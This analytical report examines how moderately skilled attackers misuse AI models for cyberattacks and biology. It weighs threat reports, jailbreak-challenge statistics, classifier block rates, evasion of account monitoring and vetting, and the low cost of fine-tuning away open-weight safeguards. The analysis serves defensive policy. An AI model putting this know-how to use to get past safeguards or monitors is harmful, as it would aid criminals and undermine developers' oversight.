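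A written plan is easy to grade, but it may not show the value of bench skill, as Anthropic's virus trial suggests. A laboratory task does show it, but a single pass or fail at the end reveals little about where people got stuck. Testers could grade planning, execution and troubleshooting separately. They could also have each technician do some tasks with AI and others without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their participants. Comparing each technician's own results requires fewer people, although what technicians learn from the model may help them later without it.

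Even a well-designed trial can fail to detect a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer tests 40 technicians with AI and 40 without, and 30% of each group succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 20 percentage points worse with AI to 20 points better. The developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even if the model had raised technicians' chance of success from 30% to nearly 50%.

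## Comparing the assumptions with recorded misuse

Threat reports from AI companies, security firms and government agencies describe what people have done with AI models, while trials measure what people could do with them under controlled conditions. The reports are the main public evidence on whether ransomware crews and other moderately skilled attackers use AI, and what they use it for.

A threat report can show that a kind of misuse exists, but it is poor evidence of how common that misuse is. Attackers appear in an AI company's report only if they used that company's model and the company noticed them, learned enough to describe them, and decided to publish. Careful attackers are the most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose 900 clumsy attackers and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and the company detects half of the clumsy ones and 5% of the careful ones. It would find 450 clumsy attackers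 and five careful ones, so careful attackers would appear to be about 1% of the total instead of 10%.

An account also does not always correspond to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity looked like that of the keys' owners.

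Security firms and governments miss different things. A security firm may recover files from an attacker's own machine, while a government agency hears mostly from victims. If all three kinds of source agree, that is better evidence than any one of them alone.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

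Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm and which interface the attacker used, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

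Attackers may have become more dangerous, but better detection could produce the same pattern, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. If the true mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole rise. That would be a big improvement in six months, but a 1.5-fold improvement would have been enough to raise the higher-risk share from 33.5% to 43%.

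The scoring could also have contributed. Part of the score reflects what the model can do, so the same request might score higher when an attacker sends it to a newer model. The cutoff between low and medium risk also falls near the median account, where scores are probably close together, so a modest general increase could move many accounts across it.

The study's findings on skill are more relevant to the middle tier. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company says the gap is small because AI can now carry out highly technical tasks for people who lack the skill. Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts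 for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The technique counts cover only what people used Claude for, and a skilled attacker who already has good tools has less reason to ask Claude for them. Attackers with very different abilities could therefore make similar requests. The counts also don't measure how well anyone carried out a technique. One state-linked espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

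The way investigators selected accounts could also hide a link between skill and risk. If they examined accounts because the user seemed skilled or the activity seemed harmful, they would have left out most accounts that showed neither sign. Skill and harm would then look less closely related in the study than they are among attackers in general.

Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, taking into account how much expertise the work required. But Claude may have supplied much of that expertise, so the grade reflects what the attacker could do with AI rather than alone.

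The study is more informative about what attackers wanted. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, which is preparation for an attack. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw more specialists building tools for break-ins and more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live attacks. So attackers of every skill level seem to have changed how they used the model over the same period.

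### Criminals and independent operators

Anthropic's September report gives more detail about the people involved in individual operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are a better guide to what attackers can achieve with Claude than to what most attackers do. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than its Mythos models.

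Three more cases come from other publications. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI sessions were obtained by researchers at OALABS, a security research group. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* discusses a breach of Mexican government agencies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who sold AI-written ransomware.

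| Operator | Recorded outcome | What is known of their skill without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology provider; access to an airline's passenger records | The collective was known for large thefts, but the affiliates' own skill is unclear |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim and at least $1.5 million sought; about thirty AI companies attacked in four days | A history of intrusions against hotel-booking and financial platforms |
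| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organisations | Unknown |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About fifty organisations targeted and at least two companies breached | The students were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company |
| Attacker in the OALABS sessions | At least 14 companies breached, with no confirmed profit | Apparently little |
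| Operator who attacked Mexican agencies | Nine government agencies breached | "Capable", according to CSIS |
| Ransomware seller (2025) | AI-written ransomware put on sale | Basic coding skills |

The last column is the least certain. A criminal record is some evidence of skill, but the earlier crimes may also have involved AI. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and left it to work out the details, and that they may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. They might still have managed the thefts by themselves, but more slowly. One breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft, and nobody knows how long the same people would have needed without Claude.

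The hacktivist is even harder to judge. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. With Claude's help, this person exploited a previously undocumented flaw and built a searchable database, with tens of millions of rows, of people linked to a political movement. Either an amateur who relied on Claude for nearly everything or an experienced programmer with a political grievance might have done this. Anthropic describes no earlier attacks by this person that would help show which is right.

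The two students most closely match the "moderately skilled actor" in Amazon's framework, who has undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations. The group's choice of intelligence targets suggests a link to the state, but its members still had middle-tier training. In a single month, one of its automated research projects identified more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment.

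Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases show small groups and individuals running campaigns that its investigators think would once have needed a team. But the company notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a human directed every step. It also takes skill to know which data is valuable and how to extort its owner, and experienced criminals are better at this.

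### What attackers' own logs show

The OALABS case is useful because no AI company selected it. The attacker had copied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run software, onto someone else's server. The server's owner found them and gave the files to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker typically gave vague instructions and let Claude find weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and collect the data.

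His inexperience was obvious elsewhere. He once asked Claude to improve a CV that contained his full name, location and education. He also had trouble turning stolen data into money. The agents refused most often when he asked how to profit from it, and although he eventually got a list of strategies, the logs contain no evidence that any worked. AI seems to have brought him close to the level of a competent intruder on the technical side of the crime, while leaving him an amateur at the rest. Even the technical improvement is uncertain, because his files also contained several stolen copies of Claude. He may already have known how to break into computers, or bought access from someone who did.

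*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from the machines of many more attackers. Some attackers used AI to write malicious software, some to expand criminal operations, and many to search for vulnerabilities, including for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. The logs come only from attackers who left them where Talos could find them, so they too probably over-represent careless people.

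Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Unskilled users could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but these had limited functions and the users could do little to improve them. Skilled users pushed the models much further and built what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities".

The Talos finding seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that skill and risk are only weakly related, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic counted the techniques people used Claude for and scored the harm that might follow, while Talos judged the quality of what people built. A novice and an expert could each use AI for 16 techniques, but the novice might end up with 16 crude tools and the expert with a working system. The quality of the result matters more than the number of techniques for estimating damage, so the Talos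 finding is probably the better guide to how much skill still matters. It would be stronger if Talos had scored the programs without knowing who made them, because researchers can easily judge someone's skill by the quality of their work and then find that the two are related.

### The rise that British officials reported

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees attacks mostly from the victims' side. On 24 November 2026 it said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct AI agents through an attack and were originally designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC attributed the fall in attackers' costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks,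 combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited was new, and that the tools the agents used gave the typical attacker no new capability. It still described the frameworks as providing "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. These statements are consistent if uplift includes doing more of what attackers could already do, which the definition by Goemans and colleagues excludes.

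Martin reports no figure for the rise, and part of it may reflect easier detection. The NCSC says these frameworks are noisy, so victims can easily spot them. An organisation that would have overlooked a quiet human intruder might notice a noisy agent and report an AI-assisted attack. But victims may not realise that a quieter attacker used AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published eight days before the NCSC's statement, describes a similar change in attackers' methods, from basic prompting to autonomous systems in which several agents work together. The change in tools doesn't show how skilled their users are, because a beginner can download a ready-made framework and an experienced crew can adapt one to its own methods.

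### New attackers or faster ones

All this evidence could mean that AI is raising people with little skill to the middle tier, or that it is making criminals already in that tier faster and more productive. Counts of attacks can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten victims a year, and the total then rises from 1,000 attacks to 1,500. Fifty new groups may have joined, or the original groups may now attack 15 victims each.

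Which tests are useful to a developer depends on whether AI enables novices to commit serious crimes or helps existing criminals do more harm. A trial with novices could detect the first effect. It would not detect a ransomware crew using AI to double its number of victims, however harmful the change, and a threshold that refers only to novices would not cover the crew either.

The OALABS attacker and the ransomware seller are the best evidence for the first reading, since both apparently had little skill of their own. Ready-made frameworks make more such cases likely. But "lifting" describes the OALABS attacker's case only loosely. He broke into companies as a moderately skilled attacker might, but he gained no training, money or organisation. He would presumably lose most of his ability without the agents, and he apparently never profited from the break-ins.

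Several sources support the second reading. Talos found that skill still largely determines results. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which judged that moderately resourced groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. CSIS explains that such groups know enough to check what a model produces but used to lack the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. Less skilled criminals often fail to notice a model's mistakes. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, likewise attributed the growing risk from newly discovered flaws to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

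The second reading better fits the most damaging attacks recorded so far. The extortionist had a record of earlier intrusions, the ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal collective, and CSIS considered the Mexican operator capable. But this evidence could go out of date quickly. CSIS wrote in 2026 that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". By September, Anthropic was describing criminal operations in which groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision. If agents continue to need less correction, the first reading will become more plausible.

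Better data could help show whether AI is enabling new attackers or helping existing ones reach more victims. Investigators could compare the aliases and servers used in recent attacks with older records to check whether the people behind them were active before capable agents existed. Many first-time offenders would support the first explanation, while known attackers with more victims each would support the second. Anthropic could also break down the rise in its risk scores by skill. If the increase came mainly from the least skilled accounts, that would be evidence that AI is making unskilled people more capable, although the company would need to measure their skill separately from Claude's work.

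Prompt logs could provide a measure of the attacker's own skill. Researchers could record how often an agent made a serious mistake, whether the attacker noticed, and whether the attacker's correction solved the problem. Regularly correcting a failing agent shows that the attacker has skill. An attacker who only types "continue" may have very little, although an expert whose agent is working well might type the same thing.

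Bans could also serve as a rough test of whether an attacker depends on AI. One who does should achieve much less after losing access, while an experienced attacker should continue at a slower pace. But many attackers switch to another model. Biasini describes one who responded to a model's restrictions by moving to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

### Biological misuse

The public record of biological misuse is much thinner. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, past examples have generally come from research settings, not the real world. Anthropic's September report added five case studies from its own platform, none of which resembles the technician or the small funded group.

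All five cases involve professional researchers, some in state-supported programmes, whose work had plausible civilian uses. One, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, worked at a credible institution and probably had access to virus samples. This researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using two weaker models because Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of research on its stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help. The researcher could evidently do most of the work unaided.

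Anthropic's conclusion is more cautious than the newspaper's headline, which refers to possible efforts to build weapons. Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that researchers linked to rival states evade its access controls to do work that could also serve harmful ends, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse. A search of 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered only that activity, it could not have found a technician working alone.

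Two of the cases, both about toxins, bear on the assumption that novices are the main danger. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through, and the company says this was intentional, because the classifier is meant to stop novices seeking known weapons. These users were specialists investigating new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what such users intend, and that the company should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to people it has vetted.

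The technician would be hard to find even if someone looked for her, because many of her questions would be about routine laboratory problems that thousands of legitimate users also ask about. If ten people like her misused a model in one year, and the developer had a 10% chance of detecting each one, there would be a 35% chance that it detected none.

There may also have been no moderately skilled attackers to detect. Righetti's estimates imply that science and engineering graduates would make only about one attempt a year, and that most who tried would lack the ability to succeed. A few years without a recorded case would be unsurprising whether AI gave technicians a lot of help or none, so the absence of cases neither supports nor undermines the decision to concentrate on novices.

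## Testing the safeguards of hosted models against a moderately skilled attacker

Tests can show whether a technician would get past a developer's safeguards, provided the testers try as hard as she would. The absence of recorded attacks by technicians can't show this. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests showing that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote left open how many hours the testers should spend and what would count as failure, so readers have to compare the effort in each published test with the effort a particular attacker could make.

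The lone technician has a year and perhaps a few hundred dollars, the group of eight has two years and $400,000, and the ransomware crew has a few weeks for each victim. The crew is the most skilled with AI models and the technician the least. All three would use a model hosted on the developer's servers, where every request has to pass safeguards. Anthropic has published detailed figures on its safeguards, though it designed and graded most of the tests itself.

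### Refusals

The oldest safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, does very little to hinder a determined attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that many effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known for most AI models without classifiers, and that attackers would probably find it fairly easy to get sustained help from those models. Refusals mainly stop people who give up after one request, and none of the three attackers would do that.

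In February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older Claude models had refusal training and channels for reporting problems as defences against biological misuse, but not the stronger protections of Anthropic's best models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) justifies this by arguing that these models could help an attacker only a little, even with no safeguards. Part of its evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores for attack plans by a factor of only 1.7, well below Anthropic's level of concern. But a model too weak to guide someone through a whole project might still answer the two or three questions that have held up a technician, and a score for a complete plan wouldn't reveal that.

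### Classifiers

Anthropic starts building its classifiers by listing prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses of its models. A language model generates examples of each, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop non-experts who need sustained help, so they are not meant "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks", according to a shorter Anthropic announcement.

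| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers, invited testers | 405 people invited; more than 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak that kept most of the model's detail |
| Early classifiers, public challenge on chemical weapons | At least 33 hours for each success, 50 on average | Four successes on all eight questions |
| Classifiers about to be released, automated test | 10,000 prompts based on 25 biology questions | 99.7% blocked |
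| Released classifiers, paid bounty programme, May 2025 to February 2026 | More than 100 active testers a month | Some jailbreaks found privately; none known to be public |

Fifty hours is a small part of the time any of these attackers has, and 2.5% of the technician's 2,000 working hours, so she is more likely to lack the skill than the time. Anthropic counts 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, and only four of them answered all eight. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the total number of participants and describes the winners as teams, but success was rare by either account. HackerOne also reports that only one team used a fully universal jailbreak, so the average of 50 hours mostly reflects efforts that produced something less useful.

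Participants in the challenge had one advantage over a real attacker, an automatic grader that scored each answer. On the sixth question, even the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Lacking a grader would probably hinder the technician less than it would a novice, because she could often judge a bench procedure for herself, while a novice might not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

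Her training would also help her use incomplete answers. In the challenge, successful answers averaged 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for the same model without safeguards. Anthropic treats the gap as evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful, although it acknowledges that participants stopped improving an answer once it passed. Losing almost a third of the detail could stop a novice, but someone who has done similar work for eight years may already know the missing part.

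A moderately skilled attacker might not need a jailbreak for some of her questions. When Anthropic ran the Virology Capabilities Test through its classifiers, they blocked 72.3% of the questions or the model's answers to them. Anthropic did not want to block everything, because the test leaves out clearly hazardous information and many of its practical laboratory problems also arise in legitimate research. The classifiers blocked 100% of an internal set of questions about planning an attack. Separating attack planning from ordinary virology in this way is sensible, but a technician who is weak at planning and stuck on a practical problem might ask questions of either kind.

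All these results need some discounting because the versions that withstood the human testing were older and larger than the ones Anthropic released, and the released versions had to block fewer harmless requests. However, the new version stopped 98.3% of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for its predecessor. This suggests it was stronger against known methods, but is weaker evidence about new ones.

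In 2025 Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective universal jailbreak and use it for long before anyone else found it. By February 2026 it called an attacker finding one "plausible", but stressed that extensive testing had turned up only a limited number and that most seemed to make the model much less capable. Its contractors had found none for sale in private forums, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether none were for sale or the contractors had failed to reach the right places.

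The bounty gives a rough idea of what a universal jailbreak is worth. Anthropic's top payment rose from $26,000 in 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, or $900 an hour for 50 hours' work. That is far more than the technician could afford but only about a ninth of the group's budget. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak would still be hard to buy because the seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, sell it to very few people and happen to choose this attacker, who would risk exposure by buying it. For the group, finding a seller it could trust would probably be harder than paying the price.

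### Classifiers for cyberattacks

The ransomware crew faces different classifiers. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It tries to block ransomware, other malicious software and data theft. It also blocks work that professional security testers do every day, such as developing exploits, because a criminal could make the same request. It allows some searches for software flaws that other widely available models could find, but blocks a large share of these searches as a safety margin.

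These rules apply well beyond novices. By contrast, developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks also distinguishes output that would speed up experts from output that would help only novices, and a jailbreak that greatly accelerates experts can receive the highest score for capability.

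The scale also scores a jailbreak higher if it takes little skill to turn into an attack, and higher if it is easy to discover. One that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability. That makes sense for estimating how many attackers will soon have the jailbreak. But the crew might have the specialists and the time, and a low rating could delay a repair that matters a great deal to the crew's next victims. Anthropic can avoid this by raising a rating above the calculated score.

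Anthropic gave no hours or success rates for an experienced criminal group when it published these rules. The 50-hour average comes from questions about chemical weapons, so it can't be applied to cyberattacks. The crew's skill with AI is a reason to expect it to do better than the technician, but how much better is unknown.

### Account monitoring

Classifiers check requests as they arrive. Monitoring can detect patterns across an account's past requests, so the main risk it poses to an attacker is exposure. In the automated test, 0.3% of the prompts got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. The failed attempts would leave a conspicuous record if anyone examined it.

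Anthropic has changed its mind about how useful monitoring after the event is. Its 2024 plans described a cheap model that could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. In May 2025 it called monitoring after the event "an important backstop". By February 2026 it had given this monitoring less emphasis in its biological safeguards because it had not found the results useful enough to act on, even though monitoring could notice a slow, careful user. Anthropic still uses it in its cyber safeguards, and investigators do catch some attackers, as the 832 banned accounts show.

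The three attackers would also lose different things if someone noticed them. The technician might lose her only account and, because it is registered in her own name, draw attention to herself. The group could spread its work over eight people, though each new account would give investigators another chance to find it. A crew that buys stolen credentials may treat a ban as a business expense. There appears to be no published test in which people played any of these attackers for months on ordinary accounts to see when the developer noticed.

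If someone asks one worrying question a month, the developer can see a pattern only if it has kept the earlier questions. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had finished an internal review of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, but its announcement included no findings.

Monitoring can also interrupt an attack in progress. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that read Astra's reasoning as it works and alert security staff, who can stop high-risk activity. OpenAI introduced them during the model's development to catch risky actions and misalignment. A similar monitor on customers' accounts would be more useful than a next-day review against a ransomware crew, because an agent can steal a company's data in hours.

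### Vetted access

Some legitimate researchers need answers that classifiers block. Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking that their organisation is genuine, takes basic security precautions and has followed the rules. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. These controls are meant to stop outsiders from posing as trusted customers or stealing their credentials.

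The exemptions cover many people. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them, while a few hundred other people had exemptions elsewhere. Any authorised user with the necessary security clearance could also use a separate government service without classifiers, though only on isolated American networks. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to limit exemptions to employees who can show a need, although Anthropic still assesses the whole organisation's security.

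The technician might be one of those employees. Her job would give her a good reason for access, and her questions would look like her colleagues'. Vetting can confirm where she works and what she needs, but not what she intends. The risk from any one company is still probably small. At the rate Righetti estimated for laboratory biologists with PhDs, 10,000 exempt employees would produce an attempt about once in 330 years. This estimate assumes that the employees resemble other biologists and that nobody takes the job, or steals an employee's credentials, to get the exemption.

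If she left her job to gain time, she would lose both the laboratory and the exemption. The group of eight would find it harder to get an exemption in the first place, because Anthropic looks for an established relationship and a record of good conduct. Renting a laboratory would give them neither, though two years is long enough to start building a record. Anthropic rates misuse of an exemption as unlikely but "not implausible", and it expects to grant more exemptions.

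Vetting users could distinguish cyberattacks from authorised security tests, which classifiers can't do. The two may require exactly the same work and differ in who is doing it and with whose permission. Anthropic therefore planned to block the riskier kinds of security work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. This denies the model's help to attackers, but also to professionals who use the same techniques to protect their clients.

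If vetted professionals were given that access, the defence would rely partly on their identities and employers, neither of which proves good intentions. One of the undergraduates in Anthropic's September cases had been an intern at a security company, and a respectable applicant might later misuse the access or sell it. Tying each exemption to a particular job and client would at least require a criminal to keep up more false claims.

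### Protection of model weights

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that access soon expires. Limits on outgoing data are meant to make the theft of such a large file slow enough to notice.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 Security Standard mainly to stop non-state attackers. The standard names terrorist organisations, organised cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, so it covers the terrorist group and the criminal crew. The lone technician is a less capable thief than any of them. The standard excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

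The standard's scope excludes sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Because the term refers to access rather than ability, an ordinary engineer with no special talent for theft could qualify. The standard does cover basic insiders, who lack such access. The approval rules still hinder sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard is sufficient to stop them.

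Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to steal a model. This argument fits the technician well, because even with a year to spare she has no obvious way into a well-defended company's servers.

The argument works less well for the group. None of its members can break into an AI company, but a sympathetic employee with access could steal the model for them. The argument also assumes that the thief is the person who misuses the model. A thief could make the model available to others, and the technician would then need only a copy. Anthropic considers this possibility but thinks it unlikely, because the theft would be difficult and because it expects to notice and act if the model began to circulate. That is a separate argument, which depends on Anthropic's security and speed of response rather than on the technician's lack of skill.

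The argument almost reverses for cyberattacks, because a ransomware crew may be among those who gain most from a capable hacking model and is also practised at stealing data. DeepMind's claim was about weapons, so this doesn't refute it, but a developer can't apply the claim to cyberattacks. Anthropic's standard, as written, handles this case better because it names organised cybercriminals.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic's protections against theft would hold against moderately skilled attackers. Anthropic has hired outside auditors and specialists to simulate attacks, but its 2025 account doesn't include hours of testing or success rates like those for the classifiers. In 2025 it thought theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers". In February 2026 it wrote only "the majority", which may be a more cautious estimate or just a change in wording.

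### Which layers each attacker could get past

The published effort figures and the three profiles allow a rough comparison. Only the entries on refusals and biological classifiers are based on public test results, while the others are judgements based on how each layer is designed.

| Layer | Lone technician | Small funded group | Ransomware crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
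| Classifiers | Enough time, probably too little skill for a universal jailbreak; isolated answers are more plausible | Enough time and money; skill uncertain | More skill, but no comparable test of the cyber classifiers |
| Account monitoring | Hard to distinguish from legitimate users, but costly to be caught | More accounts and more chances of exposure | Bans are tolerable if replacement accounts are cheap |
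| Vetted access | Possible only through an exempt employer | Difficult without an established record | Possible through stolen credentials |
| Weight protection | Out of reach | Probably out of reach without an insider | Difficult, with no public measure of how difficult |

The technician comes closest to getting past the safeguards when she needs little help or already has legitimate access. More money wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to succeed, but more skill with AI models might. The group has enough time and money to keep trying, but the public tests give little idea how quickly eight determined amateurs would learn.

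### When slow, costly and visible is enough

Developers can reply that safeguards don't have to be impossible to defeat. Anthropic interpreted its 2025 standard as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and rejected the idea that safeguards must be completely effective. Stricter safeguards would block more legitimate science. If each jailbreak takes skill and time to find, and the company soon detects and blocks it, most attackers should fail or give up.

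Delay works best against people who need a lot of help. Suppose the safeguards let through one useful answer a week. A novice who needs 60 answers would take more than a year to get them, while a technician who needs three would take three weeks. She could keep using those answers even after the jailbreak was patched.

Making safeguards expensive to bypass works best against attackers who want a profit. A ransomware crew will presumably abandon a model if getting past its safeguards costs more than the crew earns from using it. But the crew can spread that cost over several victims. If one jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and works against ten victims, the crew spends five hours per victim. A group motivated by a cause has no revenue to compare with its expenses, and may continue until its money runs out.

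How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks affects how much an attacker has to risk detection. Suppose a group needs 30 days of access, each new jailbreak takes six working days to find, and each search has a 5% chance of being detected. These figures are invented, except for the six days, which roughly matches the 50 hours from the public challenge.

| | Each jailbreak lasts 10 days | Each jailbreak lasts 1 day |
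|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks needed | 3 | 30 |
| Working days, including searches | 48 | 210 |
| Chance of never being detected | 86% | 21% |

Faster repairs help because they force the group to search repeatedly, risking detection each time. If nobody is watching for failed searches, the repairs only delay the group, which doesn't stop it because even 210 working days fit into its two years.

Repairs also depend on someone finding the jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic expected that it could often fix one within one to ten days. In an experiment, researchers trained a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions. Repairs between May 2025 and February 2026 took longer than Anthropic had hoped. A jailbreak that a group keeps to itself might last much longer, unless a bounty hunter also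 discovers it or a repair for a similar weakness fixes it too.

Detection has to lead to something more serious than a closed account, because a group that can open another the next day has lost very little. A police investigation may force the group to stop. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours in Kameido complained about the sect, but its weapons work continued.

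## Assessing open-weight models when competent groups can remove the safeguards

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting all depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer can't enforce these safeguards after release. The technician, the group of eight and the ransomware crew can then use the model without the developer reading their requests or banning their accounts.

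### Which safeguards survive a download

Someone running their own copy of a model can leave out the classifiers. Monitoring works only if requests pass through a computer that somebody watches. Vetting users and protecting the weights from theft serve no purpose when anyone can have the model. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can add classifiers and monitoring, but an attacker can choose another host or use a private machine. The remaining safeguards are the model's training to refuse and any gaps the developer left in its dangerous knowledge.

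The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models in its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and emphasises that developers of open-weight models lose the other safeguards permanently. A company that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can fix only the next version, because copies of the old one stay in circulation. The group of eight would therefore have to defeat the safeguards only once, and the developer would see no failed attempts.

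Some open-weight models have safeguards so weak that a ransomware crew would have little or no need to remove them. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals with very little effort. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work at all.

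### What it costs to alter a model

Altering a model usually means training it a little further, which takes rented computing power and some skill in machine learning. Two research groups have published figures for how much is needed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied language models whose training data left out text related to biological threats. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) did the same for models that biologists use to study proteins, and also estimated the cost of undoing the filter in the earlier study.

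| Safeguard | Model | Reported effort or computing cost to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other safeguards added after the main training | Various language models | Several hundred steps of further training at most, at negligible cost |
| Filtered training data | Language model with 6.9 billion parameters | Less than $100 |
| Filtered training data | Protein models with up to 3 billion parameters | Less than $80 |

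The $100 figure is an estimate in which Maiwald and colleagues assume that four test attacks took 17 hours in total on two processors. If each attack took 17 hours, the price would be about $170. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist the attacks, so an attacker who wanted to recover everything might have to train for longer. Even several times $100 is a small sum for an attacker backed by an organisation.

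Computing is also the cheapest part. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training data to become the main obstacle. They note that researchers spent more than $200,000 making a set of fairly harmless stand-in documents and the tests to accompany it. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not know how to retrain a language model.

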